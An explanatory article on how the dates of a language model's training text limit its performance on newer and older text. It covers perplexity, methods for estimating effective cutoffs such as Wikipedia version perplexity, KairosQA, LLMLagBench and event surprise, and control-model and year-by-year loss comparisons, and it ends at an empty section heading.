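# How the Dates of a Language Model's Training Text Limit Its Performance on Newer and Older Text

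## What a corpus time window is, and why text outside it is harder

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the web. The corpus time window is the span of years from which the corpus contains a useful quantity of text. A model predicts, understands and answers questions about text from outside this window less well than text from inside it. The drop can be slight or severe, depending on how many years separate the text from the window and on what the user wants done with the text. Researchers call a model's performance outside its window "temporal generalisation", and the gap in time between training text and test text "temporal misalignment".

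### Pretraining, loss and perplexity

Models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the developers feed the corpus through the model, and at each position the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The corpus already contains the true next token, so nobody has to label anything. The prediction loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability shrinks toward zero. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, to lower the average loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give this account in the textbook chapter *Large Language Models*. Training therefore fits the weights to the text that the corpus happened to contain,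 and nearly all the effects of dates follow from this.

Perplexity expresses the average loss on a scale that is easier to read. For a text of n tokens it is

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i) )
```

and lower is better. Take a text of two tokens:

```
probabilities 0.5 and 0.125:  mean loss (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39,  perplexity ≈ 4
probabilities 0.5 and 0.005:  mean loss (0.69 + 5.30)/2 = 3.00,  perplexity ≈ 20
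```

A model gets a perplexity of 4 if it spreads its probability evenly over four tokens at every step, including the correct one. Changing only the end of a sentence to an unfamiliar name, such as that of a minister who took office after the corpus ended, could raise the sentence's perplexity from 4 to 20.

Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it works best for comparing models that split text the same way. Text from some periods is also harder to predict. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) point out that some months have longer documents, which raise perplexity however recent the model's training text is. To correct for such differences, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, write L(s,t) for the loss on text from year t of a model pretrained on text from year s, and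 define the excess loss as L(s,t) − L(t,t). This is the extra loss from training on a different year, with the difficulty of the test year removed.

### Why the weights stay fixed

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on smaller collections. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, usually labelled dataset for one task, such as sorting complaints by subject. Continued pretraining is more next-token training on new unlabelled text. Jurafsky and Martin count continued pretraining as a kind of fine-tuning, but the distinction matters for questions about dates. A large body of new text can move the end of the time window later, while a few thousand labelled complaints teach a task but contain little information about recent events.

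After training, the weights stop changing. What a user types affects the reply but not the weights. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, give three reasons why many organisations update rarely or never: they would need training infrastructure, new training can make the model worse at what it learned before (forgetting), and each changed model needs new evaluations and safety checks. All three work for a company that makes a memory system for models with fixed weights, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but Lazaridou and colleagues also complain about the cost of retraining and about models going out of date between retrainings.

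### Soft edges

In practice, a corpus time window has no sharp start or end date, mainly because a web crawl gathers whatever is online at the time, so a page collected in 2024 may have been written in 2015.

The corpus C4 was collected in one month, but its time window is about a decade. It comes from the April 2019 snapshot by Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies large parts of the web. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sampled a million of C4's web addresses and looked up when the Internet Archive had first indexed each one. They estimate that 92% of the pages date from 2011 to 2019 and that a small share are ten to twenty years older than the crawl. The estimate is rough because the Archive had indexed only about 65% of the addresses in C4 and sometimes reached a page many months after its creation, which would make pages look newer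 than they are.

Dates of writing are hard to find. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar et al., 2023) tabulates the metadata of ten large corpora. Seven include the date a document was scraped or added to the corpus, three include no date, and the table lists no date of writing for any of them.

Some years also supply far more text than others. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) lists the Common Crawl snapshots behind Teuken-7B, a model for European languages. They run from 2014 to 2023, with one from 2014, two each from 2015 and 2016, twelve from 2018 and five from 2023. These counts are a crude measure of the amount of text. The Teuken-7B paper describes the snapshots of 2014 to 2016 as often larger than later ones, but *RedPajama* (2024), which documents another corpus built from Common Crawl, reports keeping far fewer documents from those years, by a factor of up to ten for German.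 A corpus dated "2014 to 2023" may therefore contain little text from 2015.

Growth in publishing adds to the imbalance. Lazaridou and colleagues compiled news articles from 1969 to 2019 and filled a training set of fixed size by working backwards from the end of 2019. The last two years supplied 34.8% of the set. In a different news collection, which began in 2007, the same two years supplied 6.3%.

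The end of a window tends to be sparse partly because people keep writing about an event for years afterwards. This is one reason a model's effective cutoff, the date up to which tests show it has absorbed text of a given kind, can fall well before its stated cutoff, the last date of training text its maker reports.

### Four things that change with time

Some facts change over time. For example, James Borrego was head coach of the Charlotte Hornets, an American basketball team, in 2019, and Charles Lee was in 2024. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate a test of about 7,000 items whose correct answers depend on the year. A corpus that covers both years contains both names, so the model must have linked each name to its date as well as to the team.

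Vocabulary changes too. Nobody had written "COVID-19" before late 2019. In the larger news collection of Lazaridou and colleagues, about 27% of the distinct words in each month of the test period had never occurred in the training period, though this figure includes rare surnames and odd spellings as well as words like "Brexiteers". An old word can also take on a new sense, as "tweet" did after 2006. This is harder to detect because the word is in the corpus and the model makes confident predictions about it.

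The subjects people write about and the kinds of documents they write also change over time. Lazaridou and colleagues found that their out-of-date model struggled with "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", names for subjects on which public discussion had changed. When they sorted test articles by topic, they found that the model's predictions became outdated faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Thomas and colleagues ran a subject classifier over three widely used corpora drawn from Common Crawl and found that the mix of subjects moved further from the 2013 mix almost every year, while documents grew longer.

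The mix of text in a corpus can change even if nobody writes any differently. In 2017 Common Crawl widened its coverage by adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites. Thomas and colleagues found that in the same year the number of distinct websites doubled in one of their three corpora and tripled in the other two, and the mix of subjects changed most sharply. Removing text also changes the mix. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that Common Crawl had removed New York Times articles from recent snapshots over copyright concerns and stopped collecting new ones.

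These changes overlap. "Ardern" became much more common in the news because Jacinda Ardern became prime minister of New Zealand in late 2017, which is a change in both fact and vocabulary. Text written by language models is another mixed case. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector over two of the corpora, and its estimate of machine-written text stayed flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, then rose steeply. Such detectors make mistakes, but the frequency of four phrases typical of machine-written text, including "delve", followed the same pattern. Since most of the drift the researchers measured began long before 2022, machine-written text can explain only the recent part.

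The right fix depends on which kind of change caused the error. Giving the model a current staff list will correct an outdated fact, but it won't help if the model misreads the prose of the period.

### Forward and backward

Forward use means applying a model to text newer than its window. Suppose a manufacturer builds a support chatbot on a model whose corpus ends in 2025, and in 2026 customers ask about products released that spring. The corpus contains none of the new names, so the chatbot may treat one as a misspelling of an older product's name, or answer with the older product's specifications.

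Backward use means applying a model to text older than its window. A historian might want a classifier to mark the passages in seventeenth-century records that report an event, such as a sale or a ship's arrival. In *Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better*, Verkijk, Vossen and Sommerauer (2025) tested six pretrained models on a task of this kind with Early Modern Dutch archives. None matched a small model that the three had pretrained on text from the same domain. The loss function may explain this, because a model fitted to modern prose gives modern wording a higher probability and so scores authentic old wording as if it were a mistake. On *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, models trained mainly on recent text can do worse than random guessing when they must pick out a genuine period answer by its probability, because they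 give a modern-sounding alternative a higher probability.

When a model is used on text newer than its training data, the gap in time grows every month that its weights stay fixed, and nobody can train on text that does not exist yet. For older text, the gap stays the same and training text exists, though it may be scarce, inconsistently spelled, and often available only as the output of scanning software that drops or garbles words. Thomas and colleagues found that performance falls more on newer text than on older text over the same number of years, but their corpora start in 2013, so their result doesn't apply to a gap of three centuries.

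### What a random split hides

Developers normally test a model on a random sample of text that they held back from training. If the text the model is later used on comes from the same source as the training text, the loss on this sample is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use.

Lazaridou and colleagues objected that held-back text doesn't represent the later text that people use a language model on. A random split of a corpus covering 2016 to 2019 puts articles from May 2018 in both the training and held-back text, with the same officials, scandals and new words in each. The held-back loss therefore measures how well the model predicts more text from years it has already trained on. Most standard benchmarks had the same problem because they covered the same years as the training corpora. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on web text from 2016 to 2019, and several of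 its test sets came from between 2014 and 2017. Lazaridou and colleagues asked how far this practice overstates a model's performance compared with a test on text from after its training period. They first found that perplexity was up to 16% higher on articles from the two years after the training text ended.

If a test and a corpus overlap in time, the test itself may also be in the corpus. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the reference answers of several public test sets and found 24.88% of those from one summarisation set, matching except for any differences in capitals and punctuation. A test made of text written after the corpus was complete cannot leak into it.

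Lazaridou and colleagues complained that training and testing took no account of changes in the world, though they acknowledged that hardly anyone disputes that the world changes. The complaint still applied in October 2026, when Thomas and colleagues described random splitting as standard procedure and said benchmark scores were commonly pooled across years. Thomas and colleagues also cite a precedent from the 1990s. In a handwriting competition run by the American standards agency NIST, the training digits came from census workers and the official test digits came from high-school students. Systems with under 1% error on held-back census digits did substantially worse on the students' digits.

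A random split remains a fair test for someone whose texts all fall inside the window. Anyone else first needs to establish which dates the model covers for the kind of text in question, because the stated cutoff may be misleading. They can then measure how much performance the model loses on text from the years that matter, compared with a similar model trained on those years where one exists. The next step is to check whether that loss affects the task and whether ordinary fine-tuning already recovers it. Choosing a way to extend coverage is worthwhile only after these checks. For newer text, the options are continued pretraining, date labels, changes to the weights or retrieved documents. For older text, they are a modern model adapted to the period or a model trained on nothing later.

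## Finding out which dates a model covers

The easiest source for a model's dates is its maker, but makers publish them in different forms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for software developers, gives a single knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for every current Claude model and refers readers elsewhere for separate "reliable knowledge" and "training data" cutoffs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 for both cutoffs of a model released in September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but notes that the model's knowledge may end in January 2025 in some domains. It doesn't name those domains, so someone asking about drug approvals can't tell which date applies.

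Even an accurate stated cutoff gives only the date of the newest training text, and there tends to be little text from just before that date. Asking the model for its cutoff is less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared the cutoffs stated by the makers of about thirty models with the models' own answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model's answer was September 2021, almost three years before the official date of July 2024.

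A wrong date does the most harm when a question doesn't seem to be about recent events. Pęzik and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers calls for action. The model cited higher, less protective American thresholds without expressing uncertainty. The European Union had adopted 15 µg/dL as its limit in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff of December 2023.

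Researchers have built three kinds of test that estimate the dates a model's training text covers from the model's behaviour. Which tests a user can run depends mainly on access to the model's token probabilities. Anyone can compute these for a model with downloadable weights, but many models offered through a paid interface return only text.

### Perplexity on dated copies of the same pages

Editors keep rewriting Wikipedia, so each page exists in many dated versions. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that a model should best predict the version closest to the text it trained on. Their procedure has four steps:

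1. Take about 5,000 of the most edited pages and download each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Run the first 512 tokens of every copy through the model and compute the perplexity.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values, since some come from accidents such as a page that became a redirect for a month, and average the rest.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The month at 0 is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

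Every month contains the same pages, so differences in difficulty between months mostly cancel. News articles don't have monthly versions, so the team instead collected 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020 and looked for when perplexity began to rise. For models whose web text ended in 2020, it began to rise in early 2020, as expected.

The results on Wikipedia were less consistent. Three model families trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public corpus that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, had their lowest perplexity for that month. RedPajama, a suite of models built to imitate Meta's LLaMA, was trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest for mid-2019, nearly four years earlier. FalconRW's training text excluded everything on Wikipedia's own site, but its perplexity still had a minimum, around January 2020.

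To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly four trillion tokens of training text, searched it for near-copies of the 5,000 pages, and matched each copy to the most similar monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's corpus were versions from before 2023. This is partly because other websites copy Wikipedia articles without updating them, so a 2023 crawl can include an article as it stood in 2016.

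Removing duplicates often failed to thin out these old copies of Wikipedia articles. C4's makers meant to keep only one instance of any repeated three-sentence passage, but two copies of a document that differed only in spacing both survived. RedPajama's web text contained exact duplicates. FalconRW's makers blocked Wikipedia's address but missed copies on other sites. As a result, old versions accumulated in the corpora, while each official Wikipedia copy was usually included only once.

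The Pile is the exception because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. Pythia, one of the model families trained on the Pile, was also trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies. With that training data, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. The number of copies of each Wikipedia version thus seems to matter more than the date of the newest one.

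The test takes little compute for anyone who has the token probabilities. The full Wikipedia set is 5,000 pages × 85 months × 512 tokens, or about 218 million tokens, but the result was the same with any number of pages above 50 a month. Using 100 pages reduces the total to about 4.4 million tokens. Within the Pythia and LLaMA families, small and large models had their minimum at the same date, though the small models' curves were bumpier, so a small model can be tested in place of a larger one trained on the same data.

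The minimum marks the version that the model predicts best, which may not be the newest one it trained on. RedPajama's model, for example, did train on the 2023 copy and may know some things from it. Rescaling the perplexities to between 0 and 1 hides the size of the effect, because a curve that varies by 1% then looks the same as one that varies by 50%. The raw perplexities are therefore worth keeping. Some minima are broad (FalconRW's perplexity stayed low from late 2019 to early 2021), and Cheng and colleagues advise reading them as a spread of dates. The copies must extend well past the suspected cutoff. Those used by Cheng and colleagues end in April 2023, so testing a model from 2026 requires downloading newer ones.

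### Questions whose answers change from year to year

A model that predicts the 2023 version of a page well may still give the wrong name when someone asks who held a post in 2023. Fabre and colleagues wrote a benchmark, KairosQA, to test this. They started with 17 million records from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. Each record links a subject and a relation to an answer in a given year. In the Charlotte Hornets example, the team is the subject and "head coach" is the relation. They kept pairs of subject and relation whose answer changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, and then only the top fifth of subjects by Wikipedia page views, so that a wrong answer would more likely come from confusing dates than from total ignorance of the subject. After cleaning, 7,167 pairs remained.

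Each question names the year. The model receives a few solved examples for the same year, and the test then compares the log-probabilities it assigns to four candidate answers, each divided by the answer's length in characters. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice, so guessing gets about 25%. The wrong options come first from neighbouring years, and the test uses invented ones only when those run out. Most of the options for the Hornets did coach the team, so elimination doesn't help. Even with only two options, the researchers' own most up-to-date model got about 58% on 2024 facts, where guessing gets 50%.

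Fabre and colleagues pretrained a 6-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl snapshots of 2020 to 2024. They shuffled the text, as developers usually do. The model's accuracy peaked on facts from 2015 and 2020 and then dropped almost to chance for 2024. Checkpoints saved earlier in training had nearly identical curves, so training on more shuffled text did not move the peak. The researchers attribute the pattern to older facts recurring from one crawl to the next. Sequential pretraining, in which the model sees the years in order, moves the peak to recent years but somewhat weakens the model's knowledge of older facts.

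The public models tested also all did worse as the questions became more recent, and they often scored close to chance on 2024 facts. These models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 billion), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Qwen3 in three sizes from 4 to 14 billion. Within a family, larger models scored higher across the years, but their scores followed the same pattern over time.

The low 2024 scores are weak evidence by themselves, since Meta's stated cutoff for Llama 3.1 is December 2023. The decline over the years before the cutoff is better evidence, because text from those years was in the corpus. The decline also implies that, at least at these sizes, a larger model from the same family will do better on both recent and older facts, so it won't remove the gap between them.

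KairosQA has traps for anyone who copies the method:

- Fame matters a great deal. When the team's most up-to-date model wrote out its answers to 2024 questions, its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less popular half. Famous athletes give a flattering picture for somebody who will ask about regional companies.
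- The mix of questions changes by year. Head coaches make up 7.0% of the 2014 questions and 15.3% of the 2025 ones, so a small difference between years may come from the questions.
- The source data contain errors. Wikidata sometimes listed a runner-up as the winner, or the coach of the men's team for the women's, and it mixed singers with songs among the winners of one award. The team used an Anthropic model to flag such cases and checked them by hand.
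- The difficulty has to suit the model. On TAQA, an older set of 9,000 questions about changing facts, models of this size mostly had F1 scores between 1.5% and 10%, too low to tell them apart.

Unlike the multiple-choice version, the written-answer version doesn't need token probabilities. LLMLagBench, by Pęzik and colleagues, uses only written answers, so it works on any model that a user can send a question to. The team sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected by hand 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known in advance, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. That gives about seven questions for each week. The team instructs the tested model to write "I don't know" when it can't answer. A second language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 against the reference. Its scores agreed closely with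 those of two human annotators on 500 questions (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

An algorithm called PELT then looks for breaks in the dated series of marks. It divides the series into stretches, each with its own average, and adds a break only where the better fit outweighs a fixed penalty, so nobody has to decide in advance how many breaks there are. These are some of the results:

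| Model | Maker's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Breaks found by LLMLagBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
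| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

For gpt-oss-120b, the average mark fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4, it fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops may come from separate phases of training, with an early main corpus followed by smaller additions.

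The study's own results give some reason to doubt that these breaks mark the end of a phase of training. In at least eleven of the models, from nine developers, the first break falls on either 19 or 26 February 2023. It is unlikely that nine companies all ended a phase of training in the same week. A more likely explanation is something common to all the models, such as harder questions from that point on. Running the same questions on several unrelated models helps to catch this problem, since a break that appears in most of them probably comes from the questions.

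Refusals are the other main source of error. A developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a declared date, and the test will then return that date regardless of what the model learned. Claude Sonnet 4 declined about 95% of the questions after its last break. Some models guess instead. Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% of questions after its break, and a guess on a question with two possible answers, such as who won a tennis semi-final, is right half the time. In one model that the team checked, lucky guesses and marking errors together produced full marks on 7.9% of 252 questions from after the cutoff, too few to hide the break.

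Weak models are also harder to date. Google states the same cutoff for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but the algorithm found the last break in January 2024 for the smaller model and May 2024 for the larger. It found no break for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B because that model scored near zero throughout.

Running LLMLagBench on a model involves asking it fewer than two thousand short questions and marking the answers. Most of the work is in writing and selecting the questions, and this work has to be repeated because a set that stops in autumn 2025 cannot be used to determine the cutoff of a model whose stated cutoff is June 2026.

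### Surprise at dated events

The third test scores a one-line description of a historical event by how improbable the model finds it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used it to check historical-cutoff models, which their makers train only on text from before a chosen early date. Because these models differ in how they split text into tokens, the team divided the loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model:

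```
BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × bytes)
```

Bits per byte (BPB) is a model's prediction loss on a text, measured in bits and divided by the text's length in bytes. NLL is the total loss over the scored text in nats (natural-log units), and dividing it by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. In an invented example, a model's total loss on a 40-byte description of an event is 55.5 nats, which gives 55.5 / (0.693 × 40), or 2.0 bits per byte. A model whose training text often mentioned the event might have a loss of 27.7 nats on the same description, or 1.0 bit per byte.

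The History-Event set contains 2,344 events dated from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines of the last four centuries. Each prompt begins with a question about the model's view of an event, followed by the event's description and a sentence with the year. The team scored only the description and the year, then averaged the scores by decade.

For the historical-cutoff models, bits per byte stayed fairly level and then began to rise around the cutoff, in some cases shortly before it. For the comparison model, Llama 3.1 8B, bits per byte stayed flat across the decades and dipped slightly in recent ones. This is the expected pattern if the historical models' corpora end where their makers intended. Llama's average rises from 0.855 before its 2023 cutoff to 1.214 after it, a larger proportional rise than any of the historical models had, but the second average needs care because only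 38 of the events fall after that date.

A model's absolute number of bits per byte means little, because later training changes it. TypewriterLM, whose pretraining text ends in 1913, had 1.235 bits per byte on events before its cutoff, and 1.958 after fine-tuning on 1,030 examples of instructions and replies. The ratio between later and earlier events was 1.30 both before and after fine-tuning. It therefore makes sense to compare years within one model rather than levels between models.

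Even within one model, the rise in the score around 1913 reflects unfamiliar vocabulary as well as unfamiliar events, because Wikipedia editors wrote the descriptions in modern English and descriptions of later events use newer words. An average over hundreds of events also hides the few that the model knows. Those few matter most for a historical-cutoff model because they are evidence of leakage, text from after the intended cutoff that got into training.

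Luo and colleagues therefore added a recall test. They dropped 196 events whose descriptions contained a year, since a model could copy it. Of the other 2,148, they kept the 1,744 that a modern Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date and explain correctly. Each historical model was then asked to identify each event and say when it took place, and Gemini marked the replies in two ways. The strict mark required the right year and some correct detail that was not in the description, while the relaxed mark required only the detail. The table gives results for each model's instruction-tuned version where one exists. TypewriterLM has two, and the table uses the one trained on about 288,000 instruction pairs. Talkie, the largest model, has 13 billion parameters.

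| Model | Last year of training text | Bits per byte, events before / after | Recall before, strict / relaxed | Recall after, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 1.32 / 1.87 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.23 / 1.62 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.54 / 2.19 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.67 / 2.25 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
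| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 / 1.96 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no events from after 1875, but this isn't evidence against leakage because it couldn't recall earlier events either. Talkie's results are much stronger evidence, since under the strict mark it recalled a third of the earlier events and none of the 1,025 later ones. Under the relaxed mark it recalled 0.9% of the later events, or about nine, some of which may be lucky guesses. TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168.

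A few leaks were unmistakable, however. An early version of TypewriterLM, asked about the end of segregation in the United States, named the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Another reply dated the Czechoslovak republic to 1918. The team traced both leaks to a fault in the library records used to filter the corpus. The recorded date for a journal or other serial can be the year the series began, so the filter let in later volumes of a House of Representatives journal that started in 1789 and of a government report on minerals that started in 1882. The effective cutoff for some material was therefore decades later than the stated one, whereas in modern models it is usually earlier.

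Scoring the events is quick, since there are 2,344 short passages, but it requires token probabilities. The recall test needs only written replies and a model to mark them. The Google model both chose that test's events and marked the answers, so the events are biased towards those a modern model remembers. Luo and colleagues also point out that questions about events cannot show whether attitudes from after 1913 have got into a model.

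This kind of test is especially likely to mislead someone who plans to use a modern model on old text. Llama 3.1 8B predicts a Wikipedia sentence about an event of the 1750s fairly easily, but that sentence is modern prose, and the model was probably trained on plenty of modern writing about the eighteenth century. Its score is almost no help in predicting how well it would read a letter written in 1755. Finding that out requires measuring how much worse the model does on text written at the time.

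## Measuring the loss on newer and older text

The simplest way to measure the loss is to compare a model's perplexity on text from different years. This comparison often misleads, because some years' text is harder for any model to predict. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, on news articles from one year at a time and tested each resulting model on articles from every year. They then fitted a straight line relating perplexity to the number of years between the training text and the test text. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the line accounted for 34% of the variation in raw perplexity. It accounted for 93% when they adjusted for the difficulty of each test year by dividing each perplexity by the average for all their models on that year.

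### Comparing against a control model

Averaging over models requires a family of them. To evaluate a single model, researchers can compare it with a control, a second model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, including text from the test period. Both models process the same test documents. Hard documents raise the loss of both, so the difference between their losses comes mostly from the dates of their training text.

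The control has to be trained on the same amount of text as the model under test. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) compares a model trained on news from 2010 to 2018 with a set of models that each specialised in one year. The pooled model had lower perplexity, even though the specialists' training text was closer in date to the test text. A control with more training text would therefore look better for reasons unrelated to dates.

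Lazaridou and colleagues built the first full version of this design for a modern language model. They set aside 1,000 test documents from each month of 2018 and 2019. They trained the outdated model on text from the start of the collection to September 2017 and used the last three months of 2017 for tuning. For the control, they built a training set of the same size by working backwards from the end of 2019, leaving out the test documents. Both models had 287 million parameters. Because each model had its own vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces, learned from its training text, the team added up the loss over the pieces of each word and computed perplexity per word.

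The researchers ran the comparison on the public news collection WMT, a larger news collection they had compiled themselves, abstracts of scientific papers, and the German part of WMT.

| Test text, 2018–2019 | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, outdated model | Increase | Extra loss, nats per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 0.06 |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 0.15 |
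| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 0.08 |
| German WMT news | 26.79 | 30.87 | 15.2% | 0.14 |

The last column follows from the others, because the difference between two losses is the logarithm of the ratio of the perplexities:

```
WMT news:     ln(22.45 / 21.11) = ln 1.063 ≈ 0.06 nats per word
larger news:  ln(21.33 / 18.38) = ln 1.161 ≈ 0.15 nats per word
```

These figures are now in the same kind of unit as excess loss, but the control was not trained entirely on text from the test year. Only 6.3% of its WMT training text came from the test years, so the control and the outdated model had trained on largely the same articles. In the larger news collection the share was 34.8%, and Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the wider gap there to this difference. The 6% and the 16% therefore depend on how much recent text each control had, and don't measure how fast news goes out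 of date.

In all the collections, the gap widened from month to month across the test period. The same happened when the team moved the two-year test period back a year at a time. The team also kept the 2018–2019 test set and trained eleven models on equal amounts of text, with end dates at six-month intervals back to September 2012. Perplexity kept rising as the end date moved further from the test period, and showed no sign of levelling off within five years.

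### Which words carry the loss

Lazaridou and colleagues also sorted the test words by part of speech and compared each class separately. The gap widened fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and names from politics such as "Bolsonaro", "Pompeo" and "Khashoggi" were among the poorly predicted words. Common nouns drove the overall rise because they are so frequent, even though their gap grew more slowly.

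The team then picked out words that had recently become common. A word qualified if it occurred at least 50 times in the test set and was either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. This gave 287 words, with 87,636 mentions in total. The outdated model's perplexity was 110 on these words and 22 on all words, a difference of about 1.6 nats per word. Part of this difference is unrelated to dates, because the selected words include names, which are harder than most words for any model to predict.

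New words are also too rare to explain the whole gap in loss. At the WMT collection's average of 551 words per article, the 24,000 test articles contain about 13 million words, so the 287 new words make up roughly 0.7% of the text. The outdated model's loss on them was ln 110 ≈ 4.7 nats. Even if the control had predicted every mention with certainty, they would account for only 0.007 × 4.7 ≈ 0.03 nats of the 0.06-nat gap. At least half of the gap must come from words outside the list, which are mostly ordinary vocabulary and names too rare to qualify.

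A glossary of new terms would only partly repair an outdated model. It would help with the worst errors, and the model's loss on a new word falls steeply once the word has appeared earlier in the same article. But much of the extra loss comes from small increases on many familiar words in slightly unfamiliar combinations.

### Larger models

Lazaridou and colleagues next trained a 448-million-parameter model on the same outdated text. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than that of the 287-million-parameter model. But its disadvantage relative to the control grew about as fast as the smaller model's, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. By late 2019 the small, up-to-date control had overtaken the larger model, whose text was two years old. Continuing to train the outdated model on each new article did slow the decline on WMT and on the scientific abstracts.

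A null result from one step up in size is fairly weak evidence, and both models are tiny by current standards. Nylund and colleagues' results hint at an effect of size, since perplexity on news rose by 1.7% per year of distance for the smallest T5 and by about 0.5% for the two larger ones. But they adjusted all the weights of the smallest model and only a small add-on set of weights in the larger two, so the training method may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' experiments, described below, test the effect of size more cleanly at 1 and 3 billion parameters.

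### The year-by-year grid

The 2021 design gives the loss for one end date at a time. Thomas and colleagues generalised it in October 2026 by pretraining a separate model on each year's text and testing every model on every year. Their text came from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, three filtered corpora made from Common Crawl. They dated each document by the year of its crawl.

Each model had 411 million parameters and trained on 8.2 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. All used the same vocabulary, architecture and settings. Cutting the test text into passages of 2,048 tokens prevented years with longer documents from distorting the loss, a problem Lazaridou and colleagues had encountered.

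The scores form a grid in which each row is a training year s and each column is a test year t. Subtracting the diagonal entry L(t,t) from every entry in its column gives the excess loss, written ΔL(s,t). An invented example with three years shows why the subtraction is necessary:

```
Raw loss L(s,t), nats per token
                   test 2014   test 2018   test 2022
trained on 2014       2.50        2.66        2.95
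trained on 2018       2.56        2.55        2.79
trained on 2022       2.64        2.61        2.65

Excess loss ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)
                   test 2014   test 2018   test 2022
trained on 2014       0.00        0.11        0.30
trained on 2018       0.06        0.00        0.14
trained on 2022       0.14        0.06        0.00
```

The 2022 text is harder, which hides the effect of dates in the 2022 model's raw losses. They are nearly the same on all three years and lowest on 2018. After the subtraction, the model's loss rises steadily as the text gets older. Entries to the right of the diagonal are forward use, and entries to the left are backward use.

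For all three corpora, the excess loss in the real grids was smallest near the diagonal and grew smoothly as the training and test years moved further apart. Each year's model was trained separately, so if random variation between runs had caused the differences, neighbouring entries would have varied erratically.

The same pattern appears over longer spans. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on text from separate historical periods. Perplexity was lowest on a model's own period and rose steadily for both older and newer text. Each model trained on only about 10 million tokens, roughly 800 times fewer than each model in the 2026 grid. This scarcity limits what a control can reveal about old text, because a large modern model may beat a control trained on so little and still do much worse than a period model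 would if enough period text existed.

### Forward and backward losses

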